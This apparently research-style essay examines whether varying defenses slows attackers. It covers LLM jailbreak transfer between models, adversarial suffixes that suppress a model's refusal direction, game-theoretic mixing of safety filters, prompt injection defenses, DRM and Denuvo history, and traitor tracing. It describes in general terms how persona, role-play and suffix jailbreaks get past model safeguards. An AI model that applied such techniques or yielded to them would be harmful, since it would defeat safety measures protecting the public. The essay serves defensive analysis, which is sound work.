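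Internal attacks do transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, often with no loss of effect. The average cosine similarity between any two models' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A company that lightly fine-tuned one model to make a variant for each customer would therefore gain little protection, even against internal attacks. Text jailbreaks transfer too, and *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the original model's representations can be used to predict which ones will, with about 75% accuracy.

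### Twenty models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested whether models that agree on ordinary requests are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. According to an earlier version of the work, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), they applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, over two million in all. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

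They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then calculated how much the two models' lists overlapped. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't affect this score. Two of Gupta and colleagues' networks related by a random rotation would therefore count as identical, even though an attack on the internals of one would have almost no effect on the other. This kind of difference doesn't affect text jailbreaks either.

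The researchers used each of 20 models as the source of jailbreaks for the other 19, giving 380 ordered pairs. For each pair, they measured how well a jailbreak's average score on the source predicted whether it would work on the target, then averaged the two directions. No pair of highly similar models had a low result, and some dissimilar pairs had high results, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 were that large, and three of those were Llama models of the same size.

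A correlation could also arise because similar models tend to have had similar safety training. So Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. They did this with three pairs of models from different families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and few models in the study had scored above 0.5. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated.

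The imitator saw none of the other model's answers to harmful requests, but learning to behave like it on harmless ones was enough to bring the two models' weaknesses closer together. This is a problem for diversification because variants of a safeguarded model have to behave alike on harmless requests. By default, they will probably share many jailbreaks.

### Are gibberish suffixes different?

Persuasion and role-play are the clearest examples of semantic jailbreaks. A jailbreak that puts a forbidden request in a story relies on the model's ability to follow stories, which novelists and teachers need. But some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of nonsense that a program optimizes against one model. Nobody needs a model to respond to such a string in any particular way. Suffixes therefore look like implementation-level exploits, with the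 details of one model built into them as a memory address is built into a buffer overflow exploit.

Good evidence supports this view. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) concludes that optimized strings overfit the model they come from, which limits their transfer to others. For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. Those made on a small Llama model worked on a Qwen model fairly often, but those made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama. Many suffixes don't work for every harmful request even on their own model. In one test on Llama, 29 of the 2,000 combinations of 20 harmful requests and 100 suffixes succeeded.

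On the other hand, suffixes have transferred well between models in the past. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, recount that suffixes made on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. An exploit that relies on one model's private details shouldn't transfer this well.

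Ball and colleagues' analysis helps to explain how a suffix that may be peculiar to one model can still work on others. They calculated each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding activity in this direction makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. The more a suffix pushed a model's activity away from refusal, the more likely it was to work on requests other than the one it was made for. This held within all four models, and also for suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen. So few suffixes worked when transferred from Qwen to Llama that the analysis found nothing significant. The suffixes act on something that many models have in common, an internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found signs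 that other kinds of jailbreak work in a similar way, by making the model represent a request as less harmful.

Cai and colleagues use this shared weakness as a defense. A small model drafts answers to each incoming prompt, and a classifier checks the drafts before the large model sees the prompt. This missed an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than checking the prompt alone, across two kinds of attack, one of them suffix-based. The result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because they count a jailbreak as transferring whenever both models give a harmful answer. At least one of their small models, OPT-125M, had no refusal training and might have given a harmful answer to the same request without the jailbreak.

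Suffixes are a mixed case, like the attack on the file server, and a defender who varies how a model handles nonsense might stop many of them. This would matter more if attackers depended on suffixes, but Angell said in his talk that they don't work well on most current models. He said the most common and successful attacks are probably persona attacks, which rewrite a request to appeal to the model's helpfulness. Angell and colleagues also found that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than jailbreaks that put the request into a cipher, which they think is because ciphers rely on quirks of individual models.

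Even a role-play jailbreak doesn't work on every model. According to Angell, one well-known example was extremely effective on three to six of the 20 models and weak on the rest. All 20 could follow the story, but they differed in whether they refused. A listener at the talk raised a related objection to the similarity measure, that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible.

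These counterexamples are encouraging for defenders. Users need a model to understand stories and answer harmless requests, but they don't need every copy to make the same mistakes about harmful ones. A safeguard could in principle vary those mistakes between copies, as Boyd and Keromytis's tags varied keywords that visitors never used. But a tagged keyword is easy to tell from an untagged one, whereas a model has to distinguish someone writing a thriller from someone planning a crime when both use the same ordinary language.

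## How often, and how, should a defense change?

A defender who has found something worth varying still has to decide when to change it and which variants to use. Changing it frequently adds very little protection against an attacker who is only guessing.

### Guessing a key that moves

Suppose a defense has K equally likely keys, and the attacker tries one at a time and learns only whether each guess was right. If the key stays fixed, the attacker never has to repeat a guess. The right key is equally likely to be the first one tried, the last, or any in between, so finding it takes (1 + 2 + … + K)/K = (K + 1)/2 tries on average.

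Now suppose the defender draws a new key after every try. A wrong guess no longer rules anything out, and each try succeeds with probability 1/K. Let E be the average number of tries. The attacker always makes at least one, and with probability 1 − 1/K it fails and the search starts again, so

E = 1 + (1 − 1/K)E, which gives E = K.

The moving key therefore takes 2K/(K + 1) times as many tries as the fixed one, always less than double. This is why Shacham and colleagues saw little to gain from moving the memory layout after every guess. A defender could get the same benefit by making a fixed key one bit longer.

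This calculation stops at the first break-in, but an attacker who has found a fixed key can use it again and share it with others, who then get in on their first try. At a server like the one in the Apache test, with 65,536 possible layouts, a hundred break-ins would take about 33,000 tries if the key stayed fixed and about 6.6 million if it changed after every try. The difference matters a great deal for a system that people have to beat again each time they want something from it, but hardly matters for a server that an attacker can ruin in one visit.

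### When the attacker's knowledge expires

Changing the defense also helps more when the attacker learns the key piece by piece. Evans and colleagues analyze an attack on instruction-set randomization with a four-byte key. The key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but the attacker can test each byte separately. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker finds a fixed key after at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and after 514 on average. If the defender replaces the key partway through, the attacker loses every byte found so far.

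Suppose the defender redraws the key after every m probes. The attacker's four searches each take a random number of probes, and the attack succeeds only if they take m or fewer in total. For the values of m considered here, the probability of this is C(m, 4)/256⁴, where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from m. Dividing m by this probability gives the approximate average number of probes the attacker needs.

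| Defender redraws the key | Average probes needed |
|---|---|
| Never | 514 |
| Every 100 probes | 110,000 |
| Every 50 probes | 930,000 |
| Every 25 probes | 8.5 million |
| Every 4 probes | 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues consider a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because a persistent attacker soon has a better than 90% chance of success. At the speed of the Apache test, 110,000 probes would take 12 minutes. But they report that a system can redraw such keys every 100 milliseconds with an average slowdown of 14%. That would allow about 15 probes per key at the same speed, and the average attack would take more than three and a half days instead of about three seconds.

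The figure in the last row of the table exceeds the total number of keys. An attacker who could test a whole key at once would need fewer tries by guessing blindly, 4.3 billion on average. Movement can restore the unpredictability lost to leaks, but it can't raise it more than one bit above the key's original level.

A change only helps if it comes before the attacker can use what a probe revealed. This is hard when a single leak reveals everything, as with ordinary ASLR. The attacker can automate building the exploit, so Evans and colleagues estimate that only about two network round trips separate the probe from the attack. A defender could also pick a new random key whenever the program crashes, but an attacker may find a probe that causes no crash, so Evans and colleagues favor changing the key on a timer as well. Changing the key, however often, doesn't help against an exploit that doesn't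 depend on the key, or one that tricks the program into applying the key for the attacker.

### Choosing between two filters

So far every key has been as good as any other. Real variants have different strengths, and the defender has to decide how much to use each. Suppose a company has two filters for its language model and can run only one on each request. It knows of two attacks, with these chances of success:

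| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attack b | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the company always uses A, the attacker will choose a and succeed 80% of the time. If it always uses B, the attacker will choose b and succeed 60% of the time. B is therefore the better fixed filter.

The company could instead choose at random for each request, using A with probability p. Attack a would then succeed with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p, and attack b with probability 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p. Using A more often helps a and hurts b. Since the attacker will pick whichever attack works better, the company does best where the two are equal:

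0.1 + 0.7p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so p = 5/11, or about 45%.

Both attacks then succeed about 42% of the time. The attacker can guarantee the same 42% by using attack a in 4/11 of attempts and attack b in the rest. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the pair of mixes is its Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own mix alone. The company's exact mix matters little here, because the attacker's best chance would rise only to 45% if the company flipped a coin instead.

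If attackers also have an attack c that beats either filter half the time, their best chance rises to 50%, because no mix of the filters can reduce c's success. Any share of A between 25% and 57% keeps their best chance at 50%, so fine-tuning within that range gains nothing. If c worked 60% of the time, the company might as well use B for everything. When an attack works equally well against every filter, varying the filters can't push the attacker's best chance below that attack's success rate. The company can lower that limit only by building a filter that stops the attack. Jailbreaks that work on every useful variant of a defense would have the same effect as c.

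The 42% is an average for a single attempt, and an attacker may get many. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, criticizes an earlier zero-sum analysis on similar grounds. That analysis guaranteed safety only on average, so individual answers could still be harmful.

A purely zero-sum game also has the absurd solution of refusing everything. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that this is optimal for the defender if refusal always prevents harm and only attacks count. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) gives the defender −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for both a safe answer and a blocked request, so a model that blocked everyone would get a perfect score. The game has to penalize the defender for failing harmless users too. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) does this by adding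 a penalty when the model's usefulness falls below a set level. That penalty doesn't affect the attacker's score, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and what the attacker knows about the defender's plan can change the result.

### When the attacker watches first

In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a mix and the attacker observes it before choosing an attack. This is often realistic, because an attacker can watch a system for weeks before acting. Being observed does not hurt the defender in the two-filter game, since the company could publish its 45% figure and still hold the attacker to 42%.

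Switching helps only if the attacker can't tell which filter is running. An attacker who could tell would use a against A and b against B, and would succeed 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 69% of the time, which is worse for the company than always using B. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) argues more generally that no random mix can beat the best fixed configuration if the attacker can see which configuration is in use. A company whose filters are easy to tell apart, perhaps because they block different harmless requests, should stop switching and use the better one.

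Once a defender releases an open-weight model, they can't change the defense in copies that people have already downloaded. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, the defender edits a model's weights to make its refusals harder to remove and then releases the model. Attackers can examine the released weights for as long as they like, so the defender has to choose the edit that holds up best against an attacker who knows what it is.

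Stackelberg games have a good record in physical security, where the defender's current move is easier to hide. An attacker might learn how often guards check each entrance without knowing where they will be today. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the games' use in scheduling Los Angeles airport patrols, US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols, and cites savings of over $100 million for the US government. It proposes using the same methods to decide which AI model should handle which task and where to direct limited auditing effort.

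### Several kinds of attacker, and the cost of switching

A defender rarely knows who will attack. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker and chooses the mix of configurations that does best on average, assuming each type responds with its own best attack. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (*Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, 2016) applied this to a web application that could run in Python or PHP, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. They built software to convert it between the four combinations.

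The analysis assumed three types of attacker: a novice with 34 possible attacks (15% likely), a database specialist with 269 (35%) and a mainstream hacker with 48 (50%). The attacks came from a public list of known flaws, and the payoffs came from experts' severity scores for those flaws. Using all four combinations equally gave the defender an average score of −5. The best mix scored −3.25. It alternated evenly between the two PostgreSQL versions and never used MySQL, because the most powerful attacks worked on the MySQL versions. Adding variants can therefore weaken a system if the defender uses them all.

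With a modest weight on switching costs, fixing the most important flaw would also have raised the score, to about −2.4, and fixing the most important pair would have raised it to about −2.0.

The researchers' administrators rated the cost of each switch from 0 to 10. They gave 2 to changing the programming language, 5 or 6 to changing the database, and 9 or 10 to changing both. If the defender chooses each period's version independently, the average cost is the sum of Kᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs, where xᵢ is the share of time spent on version i and Kᵢⱼ is the cost of going from i to j. The best mix happened to average only 1 point per period, compared with 4.25 for the equal four-way mix.

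Sengupta and colleagues then raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL versions from 2 to 10. Once switching costs had 40% as much weight as security, their solver recommended using all four versions equally. This looks like an error, because the four-way mix was less secure than the PostgreSQL mix and, by the formula above, had a higher switching cost (5.25 points per period, compared with 5). The solver used an approximation of the formula, which probably explains the result. Under the exact formula, staying on one version has no switching cost, so the defender should do that if switching costs are high enough.

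Some drawbacks of movement are hard to quantify. Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias, of Sandia National Laboratories, warn that it makes network faults harder to diagnose and can lengthen outages. The cloud system in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) abandons a switch partway through if traffic starts to degrade, so a planned move may never be completed.

A defender may also have several options that are about equally good. Power grid operators can adjust the electrical properties of transmission lines to make an attacker's knowledge of the grid outdated. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) finds that quite different adjustments can perform almost equally well. It recommends rotating among them, because an adaptive attacker can exploit a defender who always repeats the best one.

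### When to take back control

All of these models concern which variant to run. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) introduces a game about when to change it if an attacker may already have broken in unnoticed. Two players compete for control of a resource, such as a secret key. Either can move at any time to take control, and each move has a fixed cost. Players can see who has control only when they move. A player's benefit is the share of time they spend in control minus the average cost of their moves.

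Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random time. If the defender replaces the key every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 20 days, the attacker strikes in half of the defender's intervals. Each theft comes on average halfway through the interval, so the attacker has control a quarter of the time.

The defender can also make theft unprofitable by replacing the key often enough. Suppose stealing the key costs the attacker as much as 10 days of control are worth. If the defender replaces it more often than every 20 days, each theft gives the attacker less than 10 days of control on average, so the attacker does best to give up. If each replacement costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth, the defender can keep permanent control by spending about 5% of what that control is worth.

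An attacker who can find out when the defender last moved is much harder to deter. Someone who steals a password can check whether it still works, but its owner can't tell that it was stolen. If the owner changes the password on a fixed schedule, the attacker can steal the new one immediately after each change and keep control almost all the time. The defender in the example would have to change the password more than once every 10 days to make the attacker give up.

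Irregular timing removes this advantage. If a change is equally likely at every moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. When both players' moves cost the same, van Dijk and colleagues calculate that this gives the defender a benefit of about 0.13, whereas a regular schedule too slow to drive the attacker away gives a negative benefit. In their simulations, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each change before the random timing began, which raised the benefit by 15 to 140%, depending on the costs.

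Secrecy about the overall rate is less useful. When moves cost both players the same and each chooses a regular rate without knowing the other's, each is in control half the time, and the cost of its moves cancels out the benefit. If the defender credibly announces a rate just high enough to make attacking unprofitable, but keeps the exact times unpredictable, the attacker stays out and the defender's net benefit rises from zero to almost half.

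Later versions of the game cover insiders (*BG-FlipIn*, 2025), players who learn about their opponent as they go (*QFlip*, 2019), and attackers who must take several resources or only one of them (reviewed in *FlipDyn in Graphs*, 2024). In every version, moves that take little effort are a great advantage. Van Dijk and colleagues recommended virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can be quickly restored from a clean copy. Some changes to language models take even less effort. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defense against prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a model overrides its instructions. The defense randomizes how each prompt is put together, which takes 0.06 milliseconds.

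A defensive move deters attackers only if it forces them to redo their work, however easy the move is for the defender. FlipIt assumes that every takeover requires the full effort of an attack, but repeating an exploit that works on every variant takes almost none. The defender would then have to move almost continuously to make attacks not worth the effort, which would take more effort than the resource is worth.

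### How well do the assumptions hold?

These solutions depend on numbers a defender usually has to guess. In the two-filter game, mixing helped because attack a rarely beat B. Suppose the attacker improves a so that it beats B half the time instead of a tenth. A company still using the 45% mix would now lose 64% of the time, compared with at most 60% if it always used B.

Sengupta and colleagues tested a different error by changing the probabilities of their three attacker types. Misjudging the specialist or the mainstream hacker made no difference, because those attackers' best attacks stayed the same. Underestimating the novice, the least likely attacker, changed the best mix substantially. Language models are a harder case because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the risks of using different models for different tasks are often unknown, the possible tasks are open-ended, and the payoffs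 can shift quickly.

Assuming that attackers are perfectly rational can also be dangerous, even though it sounds like the worst case. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied where to put decoys in a network. A standard Stackelberg plan often leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, then relies on the attacker choosing the one that suits the defender. Real networks contain many such ties. One network in the study had three identical servers with the same flaw, and an attacker with no reason to prefer one would spread attacks among them.

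The researchers instead planned for an attacker who usually picks better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. Across 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, this improved the defender's results by 46 to 175%. Moderately error-prone attackers did the most damage in their model. A zero-sum game avoids the problem with ties, because attacks equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) gives another example, a six-node network in which the attacker reached the target 80% of the time against a Stackelberg plan but 60% against one that allowed for uncertainty about the attacker.

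For language models, the least realistic assumption is probably that the defender has a complete list of attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most tests of defenses use such a list. Its own test used an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was supposed to protect. Only a separate filter on the model's output prevented all leaks, in 15,000 attacks. But the testers had planted the secrets themselves, and recognizing a known secret is much easier than recognizing any dangerous answer.

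Attackers can also combine methods. Fifty known tricks, used three at a time, make 19,600 different attacks. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) analyzes a game of this kind and concludes that more capacity is not enough for the defender to keep up. It proposes misleading the attacker into using an attack the defender has prepared for.

Han and Zhu accept that nobody can list every possible prompt or solve the full game. Their defense explores variations on the current conversation, as an attacker would, and blocks the ones that lead to a jailbreak. The goal is a local equilibrium, where almost no nearby change of wording would help the attacker. This is easier to reach than an optimal mix, but it does not protect against a jailbreak that starts from a conversation the defender never explored.

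## What did per-copy protection achieve for films, television and games?

Companies that sell films, television and games have to protect equipment that their customers own. A pirate can take a decoder apart, study it for months, and then sell or publish whatever works. To keep one pirate's discovery from working for everyone, these companies give each player or decoder its own secret keys and vary the protection code. They can also make each customer's copy of a film slightly different, which mainly helps them find out who leaked it.

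### Black Sunday

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, sent the same scrambled signal to every home. Each receiver contained a smart card, which The Register (2001) describes as a complete microcomputer that looked like a credit card. The card controlled which channels the receiver could unscramble, and pirates sold cards reprogrammed to unlock channels without a subscription. In 1999 the reprogrammed cards cost about $325 to $425 on the black market, according to the US Department of Justice.

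DirecTV could alter the cards by sending code through the satellite signal. Techdirt's *DirecTV Hacks Back Hacked Smart Cards* reports that it made small changes over about a year, which stopped hacked cards from working until someone reprogrammed them. The changes were also parts of a larger countermeasure, which DirecTV used to disable the hacked cards on Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* adds that this left the words "GAME OVER" in the cards' memory.

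Coding Horror cites an estimate of 100,000 destroyed cards, which would have ended 98% of the piracy. The Los Angeles Business Journal put the number in the hundreds of thousands. DirecTV designed its countermeasures by studying the programs on cards it had seized. One signal could then disable every card with the same weakness, so in this case identical copies hurt the pirates.

DirecTV called its disabling of pirate cards before January's Super Bowl "by far our most successful effort", Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* reports. But dozens of websites were soon offering repairs, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*, and Mercer, speaking for DirecTV, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that such measures were "a short-term solution". Even so, a viewer who repaired a card in March had missed the game.

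### Keys and programs on Blu-ray discs

Blu-ray discs use an encryption system called AACS, which gives players different sets of device keys. If pirates extract a player's keys, the system's administrators can revoke them, so the player can't decrypt discs made from then on.

AACS excludes revoked players with a method that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001, because the simplest approach, encrypting each disc's main key separately for every player, would make the list of encrypted keys far too long. The method treats the players as the leaves of a tree and gives each player a few hundred keys, which that player shares with various groups of other players. The disc carries its main key encrypted for a set of groups that together include every player except the revoked ones. If r players have been revoked, this takes at most 2r − 1 groups, so excluding 1,000 players takes at most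 1,999 encrypted copies of the key, whether there are a million players or a billion.

Pirates got around this by attacking what the players had in common. In February 2007 a hobbyist published a "processing key", a number that players with different device keys all calculated while reading the discs then on sale. Combined with an identifier read from each disc, this number could decrypt all those films. The administrators changed the keys on new discs and made users of some PC players install updates. Hobbyists had a processing key for the new discs within about a week of their release.

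Revoking a key protects only discs pressed afterwards. Older discs and films that have already been copied stay readable. The administrators also need to know which keys leaked, which is harder to find out when a pirate publishes films but keeps the keys private.

BD+, a second layer of protection on some Blu-ray discs, let each disc carry its own small protection program, which the player ran inside a simple simulated computer. The program looked for signs of tampering and repaired parts of the video that the studio had deliberately damaged, so a copying tool that skipped it would produce a damaged copy. The first BD+ discs appeared in October 2007, and a commercial tool could copy them by March 2008. A new generation of BD+ programs appeared in November 2008 and was defeated in late December.

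The programs could differ from disc to disc, but all had to run on every licensed player, so the simulated computer had to stay the same. Pirates could build an imitation of it and run the disc's own program there to repair the film. The studios could respond with programs that tested for flaws in the imitation, which gained them weeks or months each time.

### Why one copy is enough

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft gave a general reason why these measures could not stop piracy. They used "darknet" to mean the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content. They assumed that some users will always be able to get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. One person who defeats the protection can then supply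 everyone else, so nobody else has to defeat it.

Individual keys can stop a copying tool from working on every player, but they can't stop a film decrypted by one player from playing on all of them. The film is only as safe as the weakest player, so adding different players can increase the risk. Suppose there are 200 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being broken in a given month. The chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That is the risk the film's owner faces, even though an average of 198 models would remain intact.

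The argument depends on how easily people can share copies. Biddle and colleagues expected the darknet to suffer setbacks but not to disappear. They also noted that if people could share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well, because each group would have to break it separately.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

Denuvo, which belongs to the security company Irdeto, protects PC games by tying each customer's license to their hardware and building checks into each game's own program. To remove the checks, a cracker has to find them in that particular game, which could take months, as TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) explains.

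Varying the license for each customer does nothing once a cracker has removed the checks, because anyone can copy the result. The variation between games is what slows pirates down, since removing the checks from one game leaves the next one protected. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* gives a rough history of how long this took:

| Period | How long Denuvo held |
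|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Often less than a day |
| From 2018 | Weeks or months, until a full crack in 2019 |
| 2020–2025 | Well past release; most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | Hours for some major games |

Apparently only two crackers were working on Denuvo between 2020 and 2025. If each game had taken one of them 41 days, the two could have cracked about 18 games a year. The shortage of crackers protected publishers as much as the difficulty of cracking each game did.

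Delaying a crack by a few weeks protects a game's revenue. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games that used Denuvo between 2014 and 2022. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports his estimate that a crack in the first week cost a game 20% of its revenue, while one after six weeks cost 5%. For a game that would otherwise earn $100 million, that difference is about $15 million. After twelve weeks a crack made practically no difference, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection at little cost, according to heise online's *Games*.

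He had no direct sales figures, so he estimated sales from user reviews and player counts. Crackers might also have targeted the most popular games first, which would distort the comparison, but he found that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any sooner. In summaries of the study, heise online puts the average loss at 15% and Slashdot puts it at 19%.

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a way around Denuvo that didn't require reverse-engineering each game. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system. When Denuvo queries the processor to check for tampering, the hypervisor intercepts the query and returns false data. The code Denuvo adds can differ from game to game, but every game runs on the same kinds of processor and has to rely on the data they return.

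Bypassing the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* took pirates much less work than removing it. They had a hypervisor bypass about an hour after the game's release in 2026. A cracker known as voices38 took 41 days to remove the protection, according to Flores's *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*. That spring, a piracy forum listed every non-VR Denuvo game as cracked or bypassed, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*.

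To use the bypass, people had to turn off important Windows security features and trust a stranger's program with complete control of their computer. Irdeto promised a countermeasure, and TechSpot noted one game that had apparently taken days to bypass instead of hours. Denuvo also sued voices38 in September 2026 over cracks for 26 games, as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports. The group behind the bypasses then disbanded, with a member citing legal worries, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). When so few people can bypass the protection, a lawsuit may achieve more than another layer of code, although the cracks already in circulation still work.

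### When AI does the repetitive work

AI agents could end that shortage of labor. Decompiling a moderately sized game, which means reconstructing its source code from the finished program, used to take several volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists coordinated such projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had "broken" the community side of the work.

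TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the change partly to how hobbyists check their results. They compile the reconstructed code and compare it with the original game byte for byte. An agent can repeat this test for hours without a person checking its work. Many of the recent successes also built on five or six years of work by volunteers.

Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes decompiling a first-person shooter without such a test. He and his collaborators had three agents decompile the game and a fourth review the results. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and it would start and load maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left some out, and the reviewer had accepted their explanations. The team then set out to build an automatic check that would pass or fail each function. Tom's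 Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83% of the functions matched the original exactly by October.

AI models are quickly getting better at reverse-engineering software. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests how well models understand programs without their source code. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88% of the challenges on the first attempt, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

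Most of these projects involved older games, whose code was not built to resist analysis as Denuvo's is. Removing copy protection is a different task, but it can also be tested, by checking whether the game runs without a license. Notebookcheck reports that cracks for six Denuvo games were released in about 24 hours in early September 2026, five of them by voices38. This does not show that AI was involved, and voices38 may have prepared the cracks over months. But per-title protection multiplies the work by the number of titles, which deters people much more than it deters agents that can work on many titles at once.

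### Recipes and continuing help

Some harmful answers from a language model can be shared like a decrypted film. Someone who gets a model to write complete instructions for making a poison can pass them on to people who have never used a jailbreak. For such answers, giving each deployment a different safeguard has the same weakness as giving each player different keys, because the instructions only have to leak once, from whichever deployment is weakest.

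For answers like these, Denuvo's variation between games is a better model than its variation between customers, because stopping universal jailbreaks matters more here than stopping transferable ones. A defender would want each forbidden question to require a new jailbreak, so that extracting one answer doesn't help with the next.

Delay is also less useful against jailbreaks than it was for game publishers. A game earns most of its money in its first few weeks, but instructions for a poison are as dangerous in the second year as in the first. Delay helps only if the defender uses the time, for example to restrict the ingredients.

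The comparison with films has limits. Anyone can see whether a pirated film plays, but a novice can't easily tell whether an extracted recipe is correct, and a mistake may be dangerous to anyone who follows the recipe. The novice may also get stuck and need to ask what went wrong, and text that someone else has already extracted can't answer every such question.

At that point the model is more like satellite television. Someone who wants help with one failed experiment after another, or wants an agent to carry out a long computer intrusion, has to keep getting past the safeguard. If the defender changes it halfway through, the attacker loses help they still needed, as the pirates lost access to the Super Bowl. Using different safeguards on different deployments also helps here, because one person's jailbreak may not work for the next person. None of this applies to open-weight models that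 people have already downloaded.

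## Can individual copies show who leaked a break?

If every customer's copy is different, a company may be able to tell whose copy a leak came from. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. Tracing doesn't undo the leak, but the company can cut off the leaker's access or sue them, and customers who know this may decide not to leak.

*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed a way to trace leaked keys in services such as pay television, where a dishonest subscriber can build and sell pirate decoders that use the keys from a legitimate one. If all subscribers have the same keys, a captured pirate decoder can't be traced to its source. Giving each subscriber a single unique key makes the decoder traceable, but the broadcaster must then encrypt each program's main key separately for everyone, the same problem Blu-ray's designers faced. Tracing schemes try to limit both problems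 by giving each subscriber a different combination of shared keys.

### A table of keys

*Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* (Meerwald-Stadler) describes a simple scheme that needs very few keys. Suppose the broadcaster numbers eight subscribers from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111). It makes a pair of keys for each of the three digits, one key for 0 and one for 1. Subscriber 5 (101) gets the 1 key from the first pair, the 0 key from the second and the 1 key from the third. The broadcaster splits the main key into three parts and encrypts each part under both keys of one pair. A decoder needs all three parts, so it must contain a key from every pair, and those keys give the digits of a subscriber's number. Twenty pairs would be enough for a million subscribers.

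Two subscribers can defeat this scheme by pooling their keys. For example, subscribers 1 (001) and 4 (100) can build a decoder with the keys for 101, which incriminates subscriber 5.

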